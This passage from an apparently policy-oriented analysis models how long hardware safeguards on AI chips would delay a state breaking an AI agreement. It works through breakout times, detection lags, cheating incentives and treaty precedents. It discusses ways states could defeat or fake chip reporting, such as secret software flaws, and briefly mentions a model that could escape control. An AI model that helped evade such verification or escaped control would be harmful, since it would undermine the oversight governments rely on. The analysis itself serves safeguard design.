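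|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting chips, cheat trains openly | day 73 | day 21 | day 94 | 3 weeks |
| Reporting chips, cheat first tampers with them to fake reports | day 171 | day 60 to 120 | day 133 to 193 | between 38 days behind and 22 days ahead |
| Rule-enforcing chips, both sides know how to free them | day 171 | day 60 to 120 | day 231 to 291 | 2 to 4 months |
| Rule-enforcing chips, rival needs a year to find a method | day 171 | day 60 to 120 | day 596 to 656 | 14 to 16 months |
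| Rule-enforcing chips, cheat has a software flaw, rival frees chips by hand | day 73 | day 60 | day 231 | 5 months |

Secretly tampering with reporting chips gives the cheating side a lead only if the tampering stays hidden for more than 98 days, the time it adds. If the chips enforce rules and both sides know how to free them, the cheating side's lead equals the time the other side takes to detect the cheating. Making the safeguards harder to defeat doesn't change that lead, because it slows both sides equally.

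The large leads arise when only one side has prepared. Every party to a rule-enforcing agreement therefore has a reason to secretly develop a way to break the safeguards and keep it in reserve, even if the agreement forbids this. Aarne and Petrie fear that the mere possibility of falling so far behind could make such an agreement unacceptable to important states.

In principle, the remaining parties could sign new rules that release their own chips. But if every party has to sign, the cheat can refuse. Requiring only a majority would prevent this in an agreement with many members, but not in one between two rival blocs. In some of the designs that Aarne and Petrie discuss, the rules expire unless the parties renew them, and the chips then fall back to a more restrictive set. Under those designs, a cheat could hold its rivals back even further by refusing to sign.

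Aarne and Petrie conclude that a reporting agreement would probably be more stable, provided that verification is enough to deal with the risks. The exception, which they don't consider plausible at present, is if breaking the rules for a few hours could bring a decisive advantage, because the others could not restart in time. A reporting agreement can also collapse very quickly, since all its members have many unrestricted chips that they could immediately use for banned methods.

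Restarting also does nothing about the dangers of the technology itself. Training its own model gives a government some protection if it signed because it feared American or Chinese dominance, but if it signed because it feared losing control of such models, it would be adding a second model that could escape control.

### When cheating first pays

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two states to ask when the threat of a renewed race is enough to hold an agreement together. They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1, and the value of both losing the race and a catastrophe at 0. Let U be the value of winning, d the chance that the race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and p the chance that the first state to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. Neither side gains by cheating first as long as

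U × (1 − d) × p < 1

In the paper's main example, U is at most 1.5 and d is at least 10%, so the agreement holds if p is below 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or about 74%. The paper's summary gives the value of winning as at least 1.5 times the status quo, but it should be at most 1.5 times, because a state that cares more about winning has more reason to cheat. The summary also allows p to be as high as 75%, which is slightly too high, since 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 1.0125.

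A second condition needs a larger correction. Aarne and Petrie write that if d is greater than 1/U, the agreement holds however likely the cheat is to win. Setting p to 1 in their formula gives d > 1 − 1/U instead. The two thresholds are equal only when U is 2. If winning is worth three times the status quo and the chance of catastrophe is 40%, the agreement holds under their rule, yet a state certain to outrun its rival would get 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 times the status quo by cheating.

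This table gives the highest chance of winning at which the agreement still holds.

| Value of winning | 5% chance of catastrophe | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times the status quo | 88% | 93% | any |
| 1.5 times | 70% | 74% | 95% |
| 2 times | 53% | 56% | 71% |
| 3 times | 35% | 37% | 48% |

In the bottom row, a state would rather cheat even if cheating gave it only a 50% chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie's figure of 1.5 for the value of winning is a compromise. They say winning would be worth 2 to 10 times the status quo if states valued territory and resources in proportion to their size, but little more than the status quo if states cared mainly about keeping what they have. The 10% comes partly from a 2023 survey in which the median of 2,778 machine-learning researchers saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie use a higher figure because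 an uncontrolled race would be riskier than average and could also cause a war. Both numbers are reasonable guesses, but the model depends on what the governments concerned believe, which might be very different.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that treating losing the race as no better than catastrophe also makes the agreement look safer than it is. If losing is instead worth half as much as the status quo, the limit on p in their main example falls from 74% to 61%.

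The type of chip affects p. If others detect cheating quickly and can restart at once, p stays close to 50%, which is safe in most of the table. A lead of more than a year could push p well above 74%.

The same formula applies to a state deciding whether to sign. If the leading state has an 80% chance of winning, and the other values are as in the main example, racing is worth 1.08 and signing is worth 1. The trailing state could make up the difference with concessions that the leader values at 8% of the status quo.

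### What a month of lead is worth

Barnett cites a range of 3 to 60 times for the yearly improvement in training methods. At those rates, a month's progress is equivalent to having 10% to 41% more computation, and four months' progress to having 1.4 to 3.9 times as much.

A lead of a few months would be uncomfortable but probably not decisive. Wildeford and Delaney describe China as about six months behind the United States in the years up to 2025, and neither country could dominate the other. The side that is behind might also steal the finished model. Wildeford and Delaney think China very likely could have stolen an American model if it had wanted to. Theft would offset a breakout even after the training run is over, when sabotage and strikes are of little use.

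A month is worth much more if the new model can do AI research. In Gan's assumed scenario, a month at the end of the period brings as much progress as ten months did at first. At Barnett's rates, ten months of progress is equivalent to having between 2.5 and 30 times as much computation. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on how different progress would be if AI did a decade's research in a year or a month, which is also conjecture.

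Estimates of how long rivals would have once AI research is fully automated also vary. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months to years before superintelligence, while MIRI thinks the transition could happen too fast for anyone to identify and respond to. If MIRI is right and the cheat is training a model that can do research without people, only a response that stopped the run would help. A rival that tried to offset the breakout would still be training its own model when the cheat's had already improved further.

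### One year, or two to three

The negotiators with Iran aimed for a breakout time of one year, and the September 2026 proposal for an AI pause aims for two to three. Its author argues that AI progress is harder to predict than uranium enrichment, and would rather plan for three years and get one than plan for one year and get four months. The author wants the actual breakout time to be at least a year because institutions are slow, and many organisations hold their top-level meetings only once a year. A two-year target falls slightly short, since a threefold error would leave only eight months.

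The proposal's target also covers research, so it isn't directly comparable with the time needed to unlock chips and train on them, but the argument for a margin applies to both. If governments need two to four months to be convinced and another month to carry out a strike, a true breakout time of three to five months is enough. Allowing for a threefold error, they should aim for 9 to 15 months, which is close to the Iranian standard. If they rely on sanctions that take a year to hurt, the same margin raises the target to about three and a half to four years.

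The 171-day breakout, which assumes 1,000 technicians and eight hours of skilled work per chip, falls short of all these targets. For the same run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a breakout time of one year requires about 36 hours of work per chip, two years about 146 and three years about 330. Doubling the breakout time takes four times as much work per chip, because the state would have twice as long to free chips and would need only half as many. These figures would also go out of date quickly. If training methods improved threefold in a year, a breakout time of one year would shrink to seven months.

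## Whether the delay makes breakable safeguards worth having

The case for a safeguard that a state can defeat rests on five premises:

1. The safeguard adds delay, so a breakout takes longer with it than without it.
2. Other states learn of the breach early enough to use the delay.
3. They can respond in the time left, and they do.
4. The response takes away what the state hoped to gain.
5. The safeguard costs less than this protection is worth.

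If all five conditions hold, a state that foresees the outcome has little reason to begin a breakout. If any of them fails, the safeguard may still be useful against smugglers, but the delay does nothing to prevent one by a state.

### How much time the delay buys

Without safeguards, a state with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 73 days. If freeing a chip from its safeguards takes eight hours of skilled work, 1,000 technicians need 100 days to free the whole fleet, and the state can train on each chip as soon as it is free. By day 100, the freed chips have done 5 million of the 7.3 million chip-days needed, and the full fleet does the rest in 23 days. The run ends on about day 123, so the safeguards delay it by 50 days. A state that finished freeing chips before it started training would do best to free only about 85,000 of them. Freeing them would take 85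 days and the run about 86 more, for a total of 171. A real breakout would probably take between 123 and 171 days.

| Situation | Run ends | Warning with a 30-day detection lag | Warning with a 100-day detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | day 73 | 43 days | none (27 days too late) |
| Safeguards that take 8 hours per chip | day 123 | 93 days | 23 days |
| The same safeguards, with a flaw the state found in secret | day 73 | 43 days | none (27 days too late) |

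A rival with 100,000 unrestricted chips would need about 90 days to offset the breach: two weeks to decide and 73 days to train its own model. The safeguards allow that much time only with the shorter lag, and with three days to spare. With either lag, they fall far short of the 365 days that new sanctions might need to hurt.

A lag of 30 days is also optimistic. With ten inspections a month, inspectors have a 78% chance of finding a broken seal by day 30, and a 30-day lag leaves no time after that to argue about what the broken seal means. Detection and argument would probably take two to four months, so a lag of 100 days is more realistic.

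Harder safeguards would help. With a lag of 100 days, each chip would have to take about 20 hours of work to open for a 90-day response to come in time. For a response that takes a year, each chip would have to take 118 hours with the same lag, or 85 hours with a lag of 30 days. If the response takes 90 days, cutting the lag from 100 days to 30 would help about as much as making every chip two and a half times as hard to open.

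Better training methods shorten this delay more slowly than they shorten the run itself. If methods improve threefold a year, the unprotected run takes 24 days after one year and 8 after two, while the run on protected chips ends on day 70 and then on day 40. The delay from the safeguards therefore shrinks from 50 days to 45 and then to 32. But with a 30-day lag, the warning time still falls from 93 days to 40 and then to 10.

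A secret flaw removes the delay and would probably also lengthen the detection lag, since a software attack doesn't break any seals. The first premise therefore holds only for safeguards that a state has to defeat chip by chip.

### Whether others learn of it in time

Part of the detection lag is a choice. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, separate four moments: a state applies the rules, it commits itself to a record of what it did, the other side checks the record, and enforcement follows if necessary. The inspecting side wants short gaps between these moments, but the inspected side may want long ones because its secrets lose some of their value before anyone checks the records.

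Suppose a state files an encrypted record of its training every month and opens it to inspectors three months later. Even the first month's record would stay closed until after the 73-day run had ended, so inspectors could use the records to prove a violation but not to detect one during the run.

The inspected side has little reason to ask for a delay in sharing physical evidence because, as Harack and colleagues point out, most ways of making hardware tamper-evident don't affect its security. They also propose overlapping automatic sensors, such as cameras, acoustic detectors, radar and accelerometers, which could detect someone opening a server but not what the server computes. If these sensors worked continuously, the first evidence of a physical attack might arrive within days, and most of the remaining lag would be political.

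Software attacks are harder to notice. Harack and colleagues' best remedy is to check each chip's reports against other sources, such as power meters and network traffic logs, each with its own secure hardware. An attacker would then have to fool all of them at once. They concede that all of these channels still need extensive practical work. Until then, the second premise is reasonable for broken seals but doubtful for a secret flaw.

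### Whether anyone responds

The Reagan administration defended the INF Treaty on the grounds that violations could be detected in time to respond. The treaty's later history gives little support for expecting a timely response. American officials became aware of a problem with Russian compliance after 2010, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2020). The State Department declared Russia in violation in each of its annual reports from 2014 to 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017). In 2017 the Trump administration was still reviewing how to respond. The United States withdrew in August 2019, about five years after the first public finding.

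Responding was difficult partly because the obvious responses also hurt the country making them. The United States considered new missiles of its own, and it could have suspended or left other arms-control agreements. According to the Congressional Research Service, several analysts warned that leaving them would remove all constraints on Russia's nuclear forces. An AI agreement would have the same weakness, because governments that end it in response to one breach release every other party too.

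Admittedly, the Russian missiles came with no deadline. A government that expects a rival to have a dangerous model in 93 days has a much stronger reason to hurry than one that learns of a few more missiles. Iran's shrinking breakout time had no fixed deadline either, and other states took almost six years to use force. Neither case shows what governments would do with a known number of weeks, but both suggest that they take as long as they think they have.

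The third premise is therefore the weakest of the five. It becomes more plausible if each government decides in advance what it will do and can do it alone. A plan that needs a vote in an international council, then sanctions, then a second vote would probably fail even if the safeguards were several times as hard to defeat.

### Whether the response takes away the gain

The strategist Fred Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection deters a state from cheating only if the state fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He considered four kinds of consequence: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and measures that go further. In a 1961 article quoted in The Foreign Service Journal (2009), he wrote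 that "what counts are the political and military consequences of a violation". Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, called what happens after detection the fundamental question of arms-control compliance.

A rival that resumes its own training is taking a restoring measure in Ikle's sense, and the cheat keeps a lead equal to the response time minus the warning time. If the response takes 90 days and the lag is 100, the lead is 67 days with the safeguards and 117 without them. If the lag is 30 days, the safeguards eliminate a 47-day lead. Each day of delay shortens the lead by a day, even when the warning is too short to prevent a lead entirely. This holds only if the rival's own chips are available for training.

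Stopping the run works differently, because a strike that arrives after the state has copied the model achieves little. With a 30-day lag, the safeguards change the result only if the strike takes between 43 and 93 days to decide and carry out, because a faster strike would succeed without them and a slower one would fail even with them. Critics who say delay has little value below the response time are right about this kind of response.

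But no government knows its response time that exactly. Suppose officials think it could be anywhere from 30 to 180 days, with every length equally likely. With a 30-day lag, the chance of stopping the run in time is 9% without the safeguards and 42% with them. With a 100-day lag, the chance is zero in both cases, because even the fastest response takes longer than the 23 days of warning. So when the response time is uncertain, a delay shorter than the likely response time is still worth something, as long as it reaches the quickest response governments could realistically manage.

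Restoration by itself does not deter a state that would rather race than keep the agreement, because a breach that ends in a race leaves it no worse off. Measures that go further, such as strikes or a long embargo, can deter such a state, but they carry a much greater risk of war.

### What the safeguards cost

The added price of the hardware is probably the smallest drawback. Aarne and Petrie use an overhead of 5% of a chip's price as an example, and think the idea could survive doubling it so that rival blocs could each build their own version of the security parts. On a $30,000 chip, 5% to 10% is $1,500 to $3,000, or $150 million to $300 million for a fleet of 100,000. Nobody has built such a chip at scale, so these figures are guesses. O'Gara and colleagues still list cost, effects on operations and lead time among the things that need investigation, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation,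 an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) warns that new features must not harm the chip's efficiency or security.

The alternatives to breakable safeguards are more burdensome. Barnett writes that if states don't trust the monitoring of chips, they may have to show each other everything that runs on them, or switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm the shutdown. *How to Catch a GPU* also treats a complete shutdown as the last resort that remains reliable when other checks leave doubt. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, leaving 100,000 H100s idle would forgo about $1.75 billion a year.

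A shutdown gives little extra warning. If a state expels the inspectors and turns the power back on, other states know on the first day, but the run takes only 73 days plus the time to restart. Safeguards with a 30-day lag give 93 days of warning while the chips keep earning money. With a 100-day lag they give 23 days, and with a secret flaw possibly none. A shutdown would give more warning to governments that expect to argue for months over a broken seal, or that suspect a flaw.

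The political drawbacks are harder to estimate. Ansari notes that the power to disable chips remotely would belong to the few states that make them, chiefly the United States, whereas the IAEA works with its members' consent and can't switch off anyone's reactor. Ansari also reports that designers of flexHEG gave up their original plan for fully automatic compliance checks, partly because governments would see the checks as violating their sovereignty. A safeguard that only reports avoids most of these problems, but it can't block a forbidden run.

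Some benefits of safeguards don't depend on breakout time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that chips that stop working without a regular signal would give thieves less reason to divert them, though they would not reveal a diversion. If governments want safeguards for export control anyway, that purpose already covers most of the hardware cost, and an agreement has to justify only the added cost of stronger protection. The fifth premise is then fairly easy to accept for safeguards that only report. For chips that enforce rules, whether to accept it depends on how likely a secret flaw is.

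### Whether a safeguard has to be nearly perfect

Rohlf argues that a safeguard "must be near perfect to provide long term value". This makes sense for export controls, which he was writing about, because the value of a delay depends on whether anyone uses it, and there nobody does. A state that unlocks smuggled chips faces no inspectors and no deadline. If it unlocks 1,000 a day, the average chip in a fleet of 100,000 sits idle for 50 days, about 3% of a four-year working life, which hardly slows the state's AI programme. But under an agreement with a 30-day lag, the same unlocking work more than doubles the warning time, from 43 days to 93.

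An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), sets a stricter standard. It requires that there be no technically viable way around the check, even by highly sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling the device. It argues that penalties after the fact mean little if a violation leads to catastrophe, so every major power would need high confidence that no other is technically able to break the rules. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse likewise want safeguards that prevent violations rather than merely deter them.

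This follows if a forbidden model could do irreversible damage before anyone responded, because then no finite delay is long enough. But the standard rules out every safeguard that exists. According to the memo, a consolidated effort could produce prototypes by the end of 2025, but flexHEG was still a design in late 2026. A government that believes the danger is that fast has no reason to wait for better chips and would have to switch off or remove the ones it is worried about.

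Later work on flexHEG relaxes the demand. Aarne and Petrie don't expect an enclosure to be perfectly tamper-proof at first, so they want inspectors to examine randomly chosen devices. They write that a system without any registry of chips could work only if the devices were perfectly tamper-proof, the rules always blocked violations, and nobody worried about unprotected chips. A safeguard therefore has to be nearly perfect if it works alone, but it can be much weaker if it is backed by inspectors and a credible response.

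Ansari sets the lowest standard for physical protection. Against companies and groups without state backing, it has to make cheating more expensive than compliance. Against states, it only has to ensure that an attack leaves evidence, as in the IAEA's system.

Suppose the chips in the example have only seals, which slow the technicians so little that a state can open 10,000 chips a day. The run ends on day 78, and inspectors who examine ten chips a month have a 90% chance of finding a broken seal by day 12. If other governments act on the first broken seal, they have 66 days of warning, most of what the harder safeguards give. Seals can't give much more warning than this, because almost all of it comes from the length of the run. A year later, if methods have improved threefold, a run would end on day 29 with 17 days of warning.

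Ansari's comparison also leaves out the IAEA's time limit. The agency aims to detect a diversion within roughly the time a state needs to turn the material into bomb parts, whereas Ansari asks only that evidence survive for someone to find later. And the attack that Ansari considers most serious, a backdoor planted in a whole production run, leaves every seal intact. Inspectors could cut open sample chips and compare them with the design, as Ansari suggests, but they might still miss a well-hidden flaw. Tamper evidence is therefore not enough as a general rule, though it is enough for physical attacks while training runs last several months and governments can act within weeks.

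### False assurance

Ansari warns that proposals which ignore determined attackers can create a false sense of security and delay better alternatives. A precise breakout time makes this more likely, because negotiators will make concessions based on it.

Suppose the agreement doubles the permitted fleet to 200,000 chips. With 1,000 technicians freeing 1,000 chips a day, breakout time falls only from 123 days to 121, because the number of technicians limits how fast the state can free chips. If the state has a secret flaw, though, the larger fleet finishes the run in 37 days instead of 73, so the agreement would lose half of its real protection while breakout time fell by only two days.

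The Iran negotiators could treat centrifuges and uranium as interchangeable because the enrichment formula applied no matter what Iran did. But a trade between chips and safeguards is sound only if the safeguards hold. Negotiators can account for this by calculating every trade twice, with and without the safeguards, and accepting only those that look acceptable both times.

Too little confidence in the safeguards is also a danger. Barnett writes that a high perceived chance of subversion could be enough to undermine mutual verification, even if no one has found a flaw. Publishing an estimate that gave a 30% chance of a flaw might have that effect, but leaving the figure out would mislead governments that rely on the safeguards. Harack and colleagues offer a partial solution, arguing that no arms agreement has ever been perfectly verifiable and that governments can adjust the many available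 checks until they reach the certainty they need.

### When only one side has a way out

Aarne and Petrie fear a one-sided break, in which only the cheating state can unlock its chips. That could leave the other states worse off than if they had never installed safeguards.

In a rough calculation, the value of breakable safeguards depends on how each side frees its chips. Assume that both sides have 100,000 chips, that the rival starts to respond as soon as it is convinced of the cheating, and that seals cut the detection lag from 100 days to 50. Without safeguards, the cheater finishes 100 days before the rival. With rule-enforcing chips that both sides have to free by hand, the lead falls to 50 days. If only the cheater can use a software flaw, the seals reveal nothing and the lag returns to 100 days. The rival also needs 50 extra days to free its own chips, so the lead grows to 150 days.

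The safeguards then shorten the lead on average as long as the chance of a one-sided flaw is below 50%. If the rival would also need a year to work out how to free its chips, the lead in the bad case rises to 515 days, and the safeguards shorten the average lead only if that chance is below about 11%. The chance may need to be even lower for the safeguards to be worth having, because a 515-day lead could be far more than ten times as dangerous as a 50-day one.

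Chips that only report avoid the problem because they never hold a rival back. The objection is therefore a good one mainly against safeguards that enforce rules.

Governments that want enforcement anyway can try to make a one-sided flaw less likely. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc design the enclosures for the other's chips, which gives both a strong reason to make them hard to open. Each bloc would then know the weaknesses of the enclosures on its rival's chips but not of those on its own. This wouldn't work for the processor that checks the rules, because a bloc could hide a flaw in it that restricted its rival's chips in unexpected ways.

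Aarne and Petrie also want independent researchers to receive randomly chosen devices to attack, and Harack and colleagues propose large public rewards for anyone who finds a flaw. Publicizing a flaw would help even if nobody can repair it, because the cheater's rivals could then use it too.

### Other ways to measure a safeguard

Three simpler measures compete with breakout time.

| Measure | Best use | What it leaves out |
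|---|---|---|
| Cost to defeat | judging whether smugglers and companies will try | how many days the work takes |
| Probability of detection | planning inspections | whether the discovery comes before the model is finished |
| Share of chips covered | tracking how far a rollout has got | how many chips the uncovered share contains |
| Breakout time | planning a response | the chance that a secret flaw has already shortened it |

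The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department estimate the cost of tampering, which suits the Act's purpose of catching diverted exports. But that cost is a poor measure of how long safeguards would delay a state. Breaking the safeguards on 100,000 chips at eight hours each takes 800,000 hours of work, whether 1,000 technicians do it or 10,000. The labor cost is about the same, but the run ends on day 123 with 1,000 technicians and on day 78 with 10,000.

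A probability of detection should come with the date by which inspectors reach it. Ten inspections a month give a 90% chance of finding a broken seal with either 1,000 or 10,000 technicians. Inspectors reach that chance on day 37 with 1,000 technicians, which leaves 86 days, and on day 12 with 10,000, which leaves 66. The probability alone works better when the penalty doesn't depend on timing, such as a fine that a company faces no matter when inspectors catch it.

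The share of chips covered is the easiest of the three to misread. Rohlf argues that unless every chip in scope carries the safeguard there is no protection at all, because the adversary will use the chips without it. Harack and colleagues say that if perfect checks cover 80% of chips, how much others should worry about the remaining 20% depends on the political reasons for the agreement. It also depends heavily on the size of the fleet. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, the uncovered 20,000 would need a year to finish the run alone. If the state starts with those and frees the rest at 1,000 a day, the run ends on day 105, which is 32 days later than it would with no safeguards. In a fleet of a million, the uncovered fifth could finish the run in 37 days. Rohlf's claim is therefore nearly right for a very large fleet but wrong for a small one.

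The value of breakable safeguards also depends on how long a state would be willing to train on a small uncovered stock. If the computation a developer can put into a run grows at a steady rate g, a run of length t that must end on a fixed date does work proportional to t × e^(−gt), because a longer run has to start earlier, with worse chips and methods. That work is greatest when t = 1/g. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) combines yearly growth of 1.37 times in chip performance per dollar, 3 times in training methods and 3.5 times in spending. These multiply to about 14 times a year, so g is 2.67 and the longest sensible run is about four and a half months. In that time 10,000 uncovered H100s would do a little under 10^26 FLOP.

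An agreement that freezes hardware and spending but lets methods keep improving raises the limit to about 11 months, in which the same 10,000 chips would do about 2.3 × 10^26 operations. The paper notes that slower progress gives safety researchers more time but also gives evaders a reason to spend longer on a secret run. A longer run gives others more chances to find it.

*How to Catch a GPU* proposes a related measure, the enforcement breaking point, defined as the run size below which a given policy stops working. It suits the search for hidden chips. For breakable safeguards on known chips, the relevant measure is again how many days a state needs to defeat them.

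Breakout time depends on all of these. The work per chip and the number of technicians determine the defeat time, the chance of discovery determines the lag, and the uncovered chips determine how many the state can use on the first day. Breakout time is the only one of the four measures that a government can compare directly with the time its response would take. Its main defect is that a single figure doesn't show whether the safeguard holds or has already failed. The parties to an agreement could publish both figures, 123 days and 73 in this example. Governments would then plan their responses around the shorter one and treat the other 50 days as a margin for argument and delay.
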